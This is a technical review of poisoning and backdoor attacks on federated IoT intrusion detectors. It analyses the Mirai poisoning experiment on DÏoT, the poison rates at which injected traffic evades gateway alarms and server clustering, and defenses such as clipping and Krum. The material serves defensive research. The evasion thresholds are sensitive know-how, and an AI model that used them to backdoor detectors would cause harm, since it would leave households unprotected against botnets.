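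An attacker who controls only devices leaves no evidence of tampering in the training itself, because the client still trains honestly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, note that a participant who only poisons data could hand over the entire dataset and prove that it performed every computation correctly. The same is true of a gateway with a hijacked camera. Trusted hardware would confirm that the gateway runs the right software, and its update is the result of training on the samples it holds.

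An update from an honest training client contains no signs of altered code, but poisoned device data may still make it look unusual. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on larger amounts of label-flipped data, the updates grew in size, which a server can measure. Whether poisoned data visibly change the update depends on how far they differ from the data other households send.

### How many clients an attacker could control

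Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that most poisoning research had assumed attackers too powerful to exist. In leading attacks, researchers assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

One study classified attackers by whether they could change model updates or only training data, whether they could see the model, and whether they attacked once or repeatedly. It treated only two of the eight combinations as practical. One attacker poisons data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other controls the client's software, sees the model whenever the server selects one of its clients, and adapts its updates as training goes on.

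A hijacked IoT device resembles the data-poisoning attacker but can attack repeatedly, because it keeps producing samples while it stays infected. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed repeated data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model, arguing that such an attacker could not adapt. That seems right if the attacker needs to tailor each sample to the model's current parameters. But a detector that retrains on recent traffic is vulnerable even to an attacker who doesn't adapt, because the same samples can enter its training data each time it retrains.

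Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers would control only a small share of clients because of the cost of compromising them. To change updates on many phones, an attacker would have to buy and modify them at about $25 each, rent a botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's security checks and might need skilled engineers to keep the malicious training code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore set ceilings of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These figures are informed judgments drawn from surveys and discussions among experts, not measured infection rates.

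The experiments tested untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower accuracy on all inputs. They used three datasets: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). With plain averaging and no defense, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
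| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. The other two datasets are listed with 1,000 and 5,000 clients, so 0.01% of either population is less than one client. The model poisoning figures are therefore rough, but the losses from data poisoning are small in both accounts.

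Random client selection explains much of this. The FEMNIST experiment had 34,000 clients, so 0.1% is 34 clients. The server selected 50 per round, so only about one round in 20 would include a poisoned client, and the other rounds would counteract the poisoning. Norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size before averaging, kept the loss below one point on all three datasets even with 1% of clients compromised.

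Limiting the size of each client's dataset also worked well. In the main experiments, each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned samples, while an average honest client had about 20 samples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 100 times the average a realistic maximum. At that size, data poisoning had a negligible effect on both datasets with up to 1% of clients compromised, even under plain averaging. A home gateway could apply such a limit because it remains honest in a device-only attack. It could also limit each device separately (see gateway filtering).

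One experiment comes close to a device-only attack. It models 50 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, that train honestly on data from their users, some of whom send poisoned samples. The attack had no effect under plain averaging. When the hostile users were spread evenly across the organizations, honest users outweighed them. When they were concentrated in a few organizations, the other organizations outweighed those few.

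This is reassuring when an edge server collects data from hundreds of similar sensors, but less so in a home. A household may own only one camera of a given type, which then supplies all of its gateway's training data for that type's DÏoT model. In that case, only averaging across homes dilutes the poison.

### Why backdoors are a different case

Shejwalkar and colleagues' results do not extend to backdoors, which they did not test. They note in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in federated learning despite state-of-the-art defenses, but has no effect as an untargeted attack.

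A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take one parameter that starts at 0, and one poisoned gateway with a weight of 0.1 whose training always moves the parameter to 1. If the honest gateways' training always moves it back to 0, the shared value stays at 0.1 however many rounds pass. Now suppose the honest gateways have no data that affect this parameter, so they return it unchanged. The shared value after $t$ rounds is then

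$$1 - 0.9^{t}$$

which is 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.88 after twenty.

An untargeted attack resembles the first situation, because honest data constantly correct the errors it causes. A backdoor for a botnet's scanning traffic is closer to the second, because clean homes contain no such traffic. Real networks use the same parameters for many inputs, so honest training would still correct some of the backdoor by accident. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the difference but can't predict its size, which the DÏoT experiment in the next section measured.

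Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions than most earlier work. They simulated 100 clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections, and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server randomly selected 10 clients per round. It used plain averaging without defenses, which matches common practice, since seven of the nine industrial platforms they reviewed listed no protection against poisoning. They ran six backdoor attacks on image data and four of those on text and tables as well.

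Random client selection again weakened the attackers. Many earlier studies had instead placed a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. The researchers calculated that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten selected for a round. The chance that a particular client is selected in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

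Chen and colleagues judged each backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of training, since success in a single round may not last. Under idealized conditions, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. Under realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the data. On hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs worked at every share of malicious clients, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, another attack succeeded at one share, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that share, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

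The rare-input attack's persistence is worrying for intrusion detection, because botnet traffic is a rare input for a detector trained in uninfected homes. This is only an analogy, since Chen and colleagues did not test network traffic and their attackers controlled training clients. They also left their results on untargeted attacks out of the paper, so it can't be used to confirm or correct those of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

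### When poisoned data can imitate a tampered update

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, in certain systems, for any sequence of tampered gradients that converges, there is a poisoned dataset that does the same harm. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* therefore calls data poisoning and gradient attacks equivalent, but whether the result applies to a gateway depends on these conditions.

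The theorem concerns personalized federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps its own model $\theta_n$ alongside a common model $\rho$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_{n} \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a client's model fits its data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ grows as that model moves away from the common one. The proof requires several things:

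- Each client's loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley with no separate local low points.
- The learning rate is constant.
- A client that supplies enough data labeled by some model ends up with approximately that model, whatever the other clients send. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning.
- The attacker can choose both inputs and labels, and can supply as many as the attack needs.

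The proof works backward from the result the attacker wants. Suppose each model has a single parameter, and ten honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 0. If the penalty for each client is $(\rho - \theta_n)^2$, where $\rho$ is the common value and $\theta_n$ is the client's parameter, the best common value is the average of all the clients' parameters. To move that average to 1, the attacker needs an eleventh client with a parameter of 11, because 11/11 = 1. An attacker who controls the training client can report the gradient that such a model produces. An attacker who can only poison data instead labels many samples with a model whose parameter is 11, so that honest training recovers that parameter.

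In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each, one attacker tried to make a linear classifier read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 poisoned samples, about 3% of the total, which contained pixel values outside the range of a real image. An attack limited to valid pixel values also worked but required significantly more data.

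According to the theorem, an attacker who controls only devices is as strong as one who controls a training client, but neither is necessarily dangerous. With a squared-distance penalty, a client's influence on the common model has no limit. If the penalty is the unsquared distance, each client's influence is capped, and even the direct gradient attack failed in the digit test.

A hijacked smart meter that feeds a personalized linear model might come close to meeting the theorem's conditions if it also supplied the labels. A camera behind a DÏoT gateway falls short in several ways. DÏoT uses one shared model per device type, which the theorem covers only as a limiting case. DÏoT's neural network also has a non-convex loss, and Farhadkhani and colleagues say that deep networks generally fall outside their result. They make an exception for networks in which only the last layer is trained,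 if the attacker can produce inputs that give that layer any values the attack requires. A camera limited to a few dozen packet types could hardly produce such inputs.

The camera comes closest to a training client's control over labels, since it produces both each packet and the ones that follow. But the theorem only proves that a suitable dataset exists. An attacker needs to see the common model in successive rounds to calculate one with the published method, and a device never receives that model. An attacker who bought a gateway and extracted the model from it would have that information, but would then also control a training client.

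### Newer results on the gap

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data poisoning can imitate tampered gradients in neural networks, where the equivalence theorem does not apply. The data poisoner and the gradient attacker both knew the current parameters, had a separate set of similar data, and could make a new attack at every training step. The data poisoner searched for images whose gradients were as close as possible to the malicious ones.

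With a basic training method and plain averaging, poisoned images that made up 1% of each batch caused three of four runs to collapse. With Adam, a common training method that rescales each step, tampered gradients at the same 1% reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Poisoned images at 1% reduced it only from 67.1% to about 66%, and accuracy stayed above 61% even when they made up 20% of the batch. The experiment shows that data poisoning can wreck a neural network, but the attack required seeing the model's parameters and preparing new samples for each training step, and a camera can't do either when its gateway trains the model.

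On the theoretical side, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that arbitrary updates can do more harm than poisoned data to a model's performance on new inputs. They measured stability, which is how much the trained model's error on any input can change when one honest sample changes. A less stable model has a weaker guarantee on data it has not seen. With $f$ misbehaving clients out of $n$, a convex loss and a particular robust averaging rule, the added instability grows in proportion to

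$$\frac{f}{n-f} \ \text{ for data poisoning, and at least } \ \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} \ \text{ for arbitrary updates.}$$

For 40 misbehaving clients out of 100, the expressions come to 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constant factors. The lower bound for arbitrary updates applies only when at least a third of the clients misbehave. Below that, Boudou and colleagues give an upper bound but do not prove that attackers can reach it, so the theorem does not settle the question for a system with a few bad gateways.

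Their explanation of the gap is still useful. A client that sends arbitrary updates can ignore the limits the loss function places on gradients, and can watch the training and change its behavior in response. The data poisoner in their model has to fix its dataset before training begins. An IoT device is a little stronger because it can send different traffic before each retraining, but it can't observe the exchange between gateways and server.

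Peng and colleagues studied clients that train correctly on mislabeled data, which is close to what an honest gateway does with a hijacked device. They proved that plain averaging has a smaller error bound than the robust rules they analyzed if the poisoned clients can disturb training only by a bounded amount and honest clients' data differ enough. Robust rules discard or reduce unusual updates, and many of these come from honest clients when those clients' data vary widely. Experiments with 10% of clients poisoned were consistent with the proof. A defense designed for tampered updates can therefore be a poor choice against poisoned data, though the result concerns overall learning error and doesn't show that averaging resists backdoors.

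### What share is realistic for IoT devices

Published studies assume very different proportions of attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, Chen and colleagues up to 10%, and much of the earlier literature between 20% and 50%. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that tampered gradients are a realistic threat, but their proof concerns what one attacker can achieve with data and doesn't address how many attackers there are. Farhadkhani and colleagues had in mind online platforms, where anyone can create fake accounts, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator has already prevented fake accounts.

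The argument that poisoning costs too much is much weaker for IoT devices than for phones. An attacker who controls only devices does not need to modify training software or keep it up to date. Large botnets already exist, so the attacker could rent or reuse infected devices and would only need to control what they send. The remaining difficulty is getting enough of these devices behind gateways that belong to the same service.

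The 0.1% ceiling also depends on a large population. One poisoned gateway stays below it only if more than 1,000 gateways train the same model. The largest federated test of DÏoT had 15 clients, so a single client was 6.7% of the total. Even a provider with many customers may have only a few dozen gateways training the model for an unusual product.

Infections are also likely to cluster by device model. Devices of the same model share default passwords and software flaws, so malware that can infect one can usually infect the others. The infection rate within one vulnerable type could therefore be much higher than an average rate, such as the one for residential networks that Kamiguchi and Nishio cite. No published study appears to have measured infection rates by device type in a federated system.

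An operator can partly fill this gap from its own records by counting, for each device type, how many gateways train the model and how many of those have raised an alarm about such a device. The second count will be too low, because DÏoT misses most infected devices on standby, and a compromised device waiting for the next retraining would look much the same.

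## How injected traffic becomes normal to the shared model: the 2020 experiment

Most of the measured evidence on device-only attacks comes from one experiment, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at a security workshop in February 2020. They poisoned their own detector, DÏoT, with recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet. In one setting, a fifth of the gateways had compromised devices behind them, and the shared model learned to accept all the malware traffic as normal. It also accepted all the harmless traffic, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

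### From a compromised device to the shared model

Nguyen and colleagues left Mirai's packets as they were and targeted the stage at which gateways collect training data. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker takes over at least one device in each of several homes, or connects devices of their own to the gateways.
2. Each device sends a small amount of malware traffic alongside its ordinary traffic.
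3. The gateway checks the mixture against the current model. If too few packets look unusual to raise an alarm, the gateway stores the traffic as an example of normal behavior.
4. The gateway trains its local model on everything it has stored and sends the result to the server.
5. The server averages the local models and sends the new shared model to every gateway that has a device of this type.

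Without the attack, gateway $i$ starts from the shared model $G$ and trains on its benign data $D_i$. With the attack, it computes

$$W'_i = \text{LocalTrain}(G,\; D_i + D_A)$$

where $D_A$ is the injected traffic and $W'_i$ the poisoned local model. The training function is the same in both cases.

The backdoor also reaches homes that never had a compromised device. If malware later infects a camera in one of them, the gateway's model classifies the camera's scanning or flooding as normal.

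Nguyen and colleagues describe the poisoning as gradual. A model that has learned some of the malware's packet sequences should treat the same traffic as less unusual in the next round, so each round of training could make the next injection easier to hide. They do not measure this effect separately.

The attacker has to get past two checks. If the malware makes up too much of a device's traffic, the gateway raises an alarm and keeps that traffic out of the training data. If the poisoned data change the local model too much, the server may recognize its update as an outlier and discard it. The attacker therefore has to keep the amount of poison small, but with too little, the shared model will not learn to treat the malware's traffic as normal. The experiment measured the range of amounts that evade both checks and still poison the shared model.

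### The recordings and the two poisoning rates

The researchers used three sets of recordings:

- 18 IoT devices in a smart home
- 28 IoT devices in an office, over 20 days
- five devices infected with Mirai, covering 13 types of attack traffic

The first two sets contain only benign traffic, recorded from the study's 46 devices. The researchers sorted these recordings into 24 device types, each with its own model, and divided each type's traffic among simulated gateways. Each gateway received about 3,000 packets, or about two hours of traffic according to the slides for Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues' workshop talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*.

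Two rates describe the amount of poison. The *poisoned data rate* (PDR) compares malicious with benign samples at one poisoned gateway:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{|D_A|}{|D_i|}$$

A gateway with 3,000 benign and 600 malicious packets has a PDR of 20%. Some papers divide by all the samples instead, which gives 16.7% here. A PDR of $r$ becomes $r/(1 + r)$ on that base.

The *poisoned model rate* (PMR) is the share of gateways whose data is poisoned by a compromised device behind them, or $m/n$ for $m$ such gateways out of $n$. Nguyen and colleagues assumed the PMR would stay below one half, because compromising devices takes considerable effort.

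The experiment used two measures of the attack's success. *Backdoor accuracy* is the share of malicious samples that the model accepts as normal, and *main-task accuracy* is the share of benign samples that it accepts as normal. The attacker wants both to be 100%.

### An example with 100 gateways

Suppose 100 gateways each hold 3,000 benign packets, the PMR is 25% and the PDR is 20%. Then 25 gateways each receive 600 malicious packets, so 15,000 of the 315,000 total packets, or about 4.8%, are malicious.

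Federated averaging weights each gateway by its number of samples, so the injected packets also increase the influence of the gateways that receive them. Each poisoned gateway has 3,600 packets. Together, the 25 poisoned gateways have 90,000 of the 315,000 packets, which gives them about 28.6% of the weight, although they are only 25% of the gateways.

If all gateways start with the same number of benign samples, a PMR of $p$ and a PDR of $r$ give

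$$\text{share of poison in all samples} = \frac{pr}{1+pr}, \qquad \text{weight of poisoned gateways} = \frac{p(1+r)}{1+pr}.$$

With a PMR of 20% and a PDR of 35%, poison makes up 6.5% of all samples and the poisoned gateways have 25.2% of the weight. The extra weight is modest in both cases. An operator could remove it by giving every gateway the same weight, but the poisoned gateways would still have 20% or 25% of the total.

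### How much poison the attack needed

For the main results, Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 gateways with traffic from a Netatmo weather station and varied the PDR and PMR. Backdoor accuracy reached 100% at a PDR of 35% and a PMR of 20%. Main-task accuracy was 100% at every combination they tried.

A higher PMR can partly make up for a lower PDR, because with more poisoned gateways, each needs less malicious traffic. According to the slides, Nguyen and colleagues also reached 100% backdoor accuracy with a PDR of 20% and a PMR of 25%. But the attack did not reach 100% when 5% of the gateways or fewer were poisoned, and the slides call 5% too low.

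The number of homes that make up 5% depends on how many gateways train the model. Among 1,000 gateways, it is 50 homes, all with a compromised device of the same type. In a group of fewer than 20, a single home is more than 5%. The experiment used 100 gateways, so it does not show how the attack would behave in such a small group, but it gives the operator of a small group no reason to feel safe.

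The 5% result may also depend on how long training lasts. In the one-parameter calculation from the previous section, honest gateways have no data that push the parameter back. With a PDR of 20%, a PMR of 25% moves it 64% of the way to the attacker's value in three rounds, while a PMR of 5% moves it only 17%. After 20 rounds, the 5% case reaches 71%. The attack is harder in real networks because honest training changes shared parameters as a side effect. Still, a low PMR might only slow the attack, so 5% should not serve as a safety limit for a detector that retrains indefinitely.

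### Why less than 5% poison can be enough

Poison making up less than 5% of all samples can produce a backdoor that works every time. DÏoT's design suggests two reasons for this, though the experiment tested neither.

First, the model predicts each packet from the 20 before it. After a run of Mirai packets, the next packet in the training data is often another Mirai packet, and only the poisoned gateways have examples of such runs. Benign packets greatly outnumber malicious ones overall, but few of them follow a run of malware, because clean homes have no malware traffic.

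DÏoT's alarm rule also lets malware traffic pass as normal without looking typical of a weather station. The backdoor only has to make the model give half of the malware's packets a probability of at least 0.01.

### When the gateway raises an alarm

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gateway's alarm separately. They took 7,688 windows of traffic from five randomly chosen device types: an Amazon Echo, a D-Link camera, a group of D-Link sensors and plugs, an Edimax plug and the Netatmo station. They added increasing amounts of malicious traffic to each window until the detector flagged it, which happened at an average PDR of 36.7%, plus or minus 6.5 percentage points.

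The paper's sentence about this result is hard to interpret because it has the attacker injecting only 36.7% to make the system "incorrectly" identify malware traffic "as malicious", which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. According to the slides, the system did not detect malware traffic at a PDR of 36.7%. The description of the procedure suggests that the alarm starts at roughly 36.7%, so this could be either the last level that raised no alarm or the first that did. If the researchers increased the poison in small steps, the two levels are nearly the same.

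The spread of the limits matters more. If the 6.5 points are a standard deviation and the limits follow a bell curve, about 40% of windows would raise an alarm at a PDR of 35%. That share would fall to about 15% at a PDR of 30% and 0.5% at 20%. With 20 poisoned gateways and a PDR of 35%, the injected and benign traffic together would fill 324 windows and raise about 130 alarms. With 25 poisoned gateways and a PDR of 20%, the traffic would fill 360 windows and raise about two.

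The first setting would therefore be conspicuous in a system that raised no false alarms during a week in people's homes. An operator might still misread it, because DÏoT can treat a burst of alarms from one device type as a sign of a firmware update. The gateways would also keep the flagged traffic out of training, which would lower the actual PDR. The paper describes no run in which the injected traffic had to pass the alarm before reaching the training data. The 100% result at a PDR of 35% shows what happens once that much poison is in the training set, but it is much less certain that so much would get in.

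The alarm also appears to go off when well under half of the window is malicious. At a PDR of 36.7%, a window of 250 packets contains about 67 malicious and 183 benign ones. An alarm requires more than 125 packets to look anomalous, so about 59 benign packets would have to look anomalous even if all 67 malicious ones did.

A likely explanation is that malicious packets make the benign packets after them look improbable to the model, as happened in the recording from the infected Edimax plug. The 2020 paper does not explain its figure, so this is an inference from one example and from how the model works. This explanation suggests that the limit depends on how the malicious packets are distributed in a window, which the paper does not report.

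An ordinary Mirai infection would send packets far too quickly to poison the model in this way. At the scanning rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured for DÏoT, an infected device would send the 600 packets in the example above in less than a second and fill more than two windows almost entirely with malware traffic. An attacker who wanted to poison the detector would have to limit the rate deliberately, which developers of common botnet software have no reason to do.

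Infected devices on standby could be an exception. At one packet every 20 seconds, they would send 360 in two hours. If all those packets came from the malware, a gateway with 3,000 benign packets would have a PDR of 12% without anyone trying to poison the model. It might then learn to accept Mirai's standby traffic, which DÏoT already detected in only a third of windows. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

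### Grouping the updates to find the poisoned ones

Nguyen and colleagues next tested whether the server could recognize the poisoned updates. Several published defenses look for updates that differ from the majority, and the researchers used one simple method to represent them. For each pair of local models, the server calculates the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their parameters. The k-means algorithm then uses these distances to divide the models into two groups. The server keeps the larger group and discards the smaller.

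With 75 honest and 25 poisoned gateways, the method removed the poisoned models at a PDR of 30%. At 20% it missed them, and backdoor accuracy reached 100% after three rounds.

The method failed at 20% because honest models also differ from one another. Benign recordings of the same product contain different stretches of traffic, and the models trained on them formed more than one group. At every PDR in the test, most poisoned models were about as close to one group of honest models as those honest models were to each other. The other distances grew enough to set the poisoned models apart only at higher PDRs.

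When this filter makes a mistake, it can strengthen the attack. K-means always produces two groups, even if nobody is attacking, so when it misses the poisoned models it discards honest ones. If it removed 20 of the 75 honest models, for example, the poisoned share would rise from 25% to 31%. In *FLAME*, a later study from the same group, Nguyen, Rieger, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed that several existing filters strengthened attacks in this way.

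Nguyen and colleagues concluded that an attacker could succeed without detection at a PDR above 10% and up to 20%. The following table puts the results in order of PDR:

| PDR | Share of the poisoned gateway's samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | Just below the range in which the researchers expected success |
| 20% | 16.7% | 100% backdoor accuracy at a PMR of 25%, and the clustering missed it |
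| 30% | 23.1% | The clustering removed the poisoned models |
| 35% | 25.9% | 100% backdoor accuracy at a PMR of 20% without a server defense |
| 36.7% | 26.8% | Average level at which the gateway raised an alarm |

The upper limit of 20% applies only if the server groups the updates in this way. If the server only averages them, the gateway's alarm sets the limit. The 20% figure is also approximate, because the paper reports results for 20% and 30% but none in between.

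An attacker can also vary the amount of poison from gateway to gateway. In a test with 80 malicious clients out of 200, *FLAME* gave each malicious client a random PDR between 5% and 20%. This filled the gap between the honest and poisoned models, and a more advanced clustering method failed to identify the malicious ones. When the server used only this clustering method as a filter, backdoor accuracy was 100%.

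The lower limit is specific to this kind of backdoor, in which the model learns to accept the malware's own traffic. A backdoor triggered by a special pattern of packets can need much less poisoned data, as little as 2% of the training data in one attack in *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025).

### Limiting the updates and adding noise

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defense that does not try to identify the attacker. The server first applies norm clipping. If an update $\Delta$ has size $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ and the bound is $S$, the server uses

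$$\Delta \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right).$$

It then averages the updates and adds a small random number to every parameter of the result. Clipping is meant to limit how far any one gateway can push the model, and this noise is meant to mask what remains of the backdoor.

The researchers set the bound at 2, based on the size of honest updates, and tried noise with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.0075. The attack succeeded even at the highest noise level. With a PDR of 20% or more, backdoor accuracy reached 100% after four rounds, while main-task accuracy fell to 94.2%. In the slides, the defense fails at a PDR of 15%, not 20%. The paper is the fuller account, but given this difference, an operator should not rely on the defense at a PDR of 15%.

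Clipping probably works better against an attacker who controls a training client and can scale up its update. An honest gateway with some malicious traffic sends an update of roughly ordinary size, so a bound loose enough to leave honest updates alone will hardly shrink it. A tighter bound damages the detector. When *FLAME* tested fixed bounds on the same kind of traffic, a bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero, and a bound of 10 let the backdoor through completely at PDRs of 35% and above.

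A main-task accuracy of 94.2% could mean many false alarms or very few, depending on what the researchers counted. In the slides, 100% means no alarm for benign traffic. On that reading, 5.8% of harmless windows would raise a false alarm. DÏoT's home test produced about 1,300 windows a day from 14 devices, so its users would have had about 75 false alarms a day. The paper, however, defines the measure in terms of "samples", a word it elsewhere uses for single packets. If 5.8% of benign packets looked anomalous, few windows would come near the 50% needed for an alarm, and the defense would cause very few false alarms.

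More noise can remove the backdoor, but it also greatly reduces the model's accuracy on its main task. In a *FLAME* experiment with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and noise as the only defense, a standard deviation of 0.01 left backdoor accuracy at 100%. At 0.08, backdoor accuracy fell to 3.5% and main-task accuracy to 66.7%. The 2020 test used noise well below that level, so it shows that mild noise fails but not how much noise the attack could withstand.

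### How far the results apply to real homes

The researchers simulated the 100 gateways in the main test using separate pieces of recordings from one smart home and one office. Pieces of the same recording are likely to resemble each other more than traffic from 100 different households would. Greater variety among real homes would probably make poisoned updates harder to detect, but it could also change how quickly the shared model learns the backdoor, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

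The weather station was never infected either, because it was not among the five devices that Mirai could infect. To poison its model, the researchers must have combined the station's benign traffic with malware traffic from other products. The same is true of at least three of the five device types in the alarm test. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model can learn malicious sequences, but a real attacker would need malware that runs on a weather station, and that malware's packets might look different.

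The researchers prepared data for 24 device types but reported detailed PDR and PMR results only for this one. Device types differ in how varied and how frequent their traffic is, and both could affect the result. The gateway's alarm depends on the proportion of malicious packets in a window, so a device that sends a lot of ordinary traffic can hide more malicious packets than one that is usually silent. The model might also learn what is normal much more precisely from a plug that repeats the same short exchange than from a smart speaker.

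Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully knew how the detector worked and what its settings were. Security researchers often assume this because a system that depends on secret settings is vulnerable to a leak, and in this case the designers had published the thresholds. An attacker who couldn't see a particular model would still have to estimate how much poison it tolerates, and too high an estimate would set off alarms in many homes at once.

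The number of compromised homes is a much stronger assumption. A PMR of 20% is 200 times the 0.1% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a realistic ceiling for data poisoning on phones. The share could come closer to 20% if infections cluster in one vulnerable product or if only a few gateways train the model. The attack in this form looks implausible for a popular product with thousands of well-maintained gateways.

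The choice of malware also limits the results. The 13 types of attack traffic in the recordings are Mirai's pre-infection and infection stages, its scanning and ten kinds of flooding. These threats are not obsolete, but the newer botnet that Poireault described uses infected devices as proxies to relay other people's traffic, and the experiment included no proxy traffic. Such traffic might be easier or harder to pass off as normal than a flood, depending on the device.

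### Later tests of similar attacks

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 2020 experiment. The nearest follow-up is *FLAME*. *FLAME* reused much of the traffic and also simulated gateways with 2,000 to 3,000 packets each. It extended the tests to 78 devices of 24 types and used each of 13 Mirai attacks as a backdoor. Without a defense, the study's main attack again reached 100% backdoor accuracy on IoT traffic, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%.

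The *FLAME* results confirm that DÏoT's type of model can learn to accept Mirai traffic, but the attackers controlled the training clients, so the study did not test a device-only attack. Four people worked on both *FLAME* and the 2020 paper, so *FLAME* is not independent evidence.

In an independent study, *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested federated intrusion detection with a different kind of model and data. They simulated ten clients, some controlled by the attacker, and planted backdoors in a detector that classifies summaries of network connections. They ran each test six times with different random seeds, which determine such things as a network's starting parameters. In one comparison, when the server used plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 84% of the attacker's inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the six runs.

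The same attack on the same system can therefore succeed almost completely in one run and much less in another. Tusar and Sazid first tried three seeds, and the results suggested a large and statistically significant difference between two defenses on one dataset. With six seeds, the difference was no longer significant. The 2020 paper doesn't report how much its backdoor results varied between runs, so its figures of 100% show that the attack can reach that rate but not how often it would. The boundary between a PDR of 20%, which the clustering missed, and 30%, which it caught, is uncertain for the same reason.

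## What the aggregation server can detect

If poisoned traffic gets past a gateway's alarm, the aggregation server is the last place to stop the attack before it reaches other homes. For each device type, the server receives one update from each gateway, a list of changes to the model's parameters. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested defenses on a detector like DÏoT's in which each update contains about 300,000 numbers. The server can't tell how many devices are behind an update, and in a device-only attack no one has tampered with the updates. It can only compare them with each other and with the model it sent out.

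Some systems hide even the individual updates from the server through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result. This protects privacy but rules out most of the checks below in their ordinary form. Rieger and colleagues left adapting their defense to secure aggregation for future work. *FLAME* includes a version in which several parties jointly compute its checks without exposing any gateway's update.

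### Why weak poison resembles an ordinary household

Suppose a share $q$ of a gateway's samples is malicious. If the gateway takes a single training step on all its samples, the gradient is

$$g = (1-q)\,g_B + q\,g_A$$

where $g_B$ is the average gradient of the benign samples and $g_A$ that of the malicious ones. Without the poison it would have been $g_B$, so the poison shifts it by $q(g_A - g_B)$. The server can notice this shift only if it is larger than the usual differences between clean households.

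For example, suppose $g_A$ and $g_B$ are 3 units apart and two clean households typically differ by 0.6. The poisoned update stands out once $3q$ exceeds 0.6, when more than 20% of the gateway's samples are malicious (a PDR above 25%). If clean households differ by 1.2 instead, the threshold rises to 40% of the samples, or a PDR of 67%. Updates follow this rule only roughly because real training takes many steps, but the rule fits the 2020 experiment, in which clustering caught the poisoned updates at a PDR of 30% and missed them at 20%.

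A server that lowers its tolerance to catch weaker poison will reject more honest gateways. Even a correct rejection discards benign data, because at a PDR of 20% five of every six packets behind the update are benign. The server also tends to wrongly reject updates from the same unusual households in every round. The shared model then never learns how their devices behave and is likely to give them more false alarms.

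### Keeping the updates that agree

Krum, one of the oldest defenses, keeps a single update and discards all the others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defenses, describe how it works. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server gives each update $\Delta_i$ a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the new shared update. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

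Krum works well if honest updates lie close together, but it can pick a poisoned update if they don't. In an example with seven gateways and a single parameter, five clean gateways return 0.0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and two poisoned ones return 0.9 and 1.0, close together because they trained on the same malware traffic. With $f = 2$, Krum scores each value by adding its three smallest squared distances to the other values. The value 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of all seven, so Krum selects this poisoned value as the shared parameter.

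Krum also limits accuracy when nobody is attacking. In a test by Rieger and colleagues with no malicious clients, main-task accuracy stopped rising at 60% because the server kept choosing models that represented the majority's data.

Other defenses sort the updates into groups and discard the suspicious ones. Many compare the direction of two updates instead of the distance between them:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

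This cosine distance stays the same if an attacker scales an update. That property helps against a compromised training client, but it makes less difference in a device-only attack, where nobody scales the updates.

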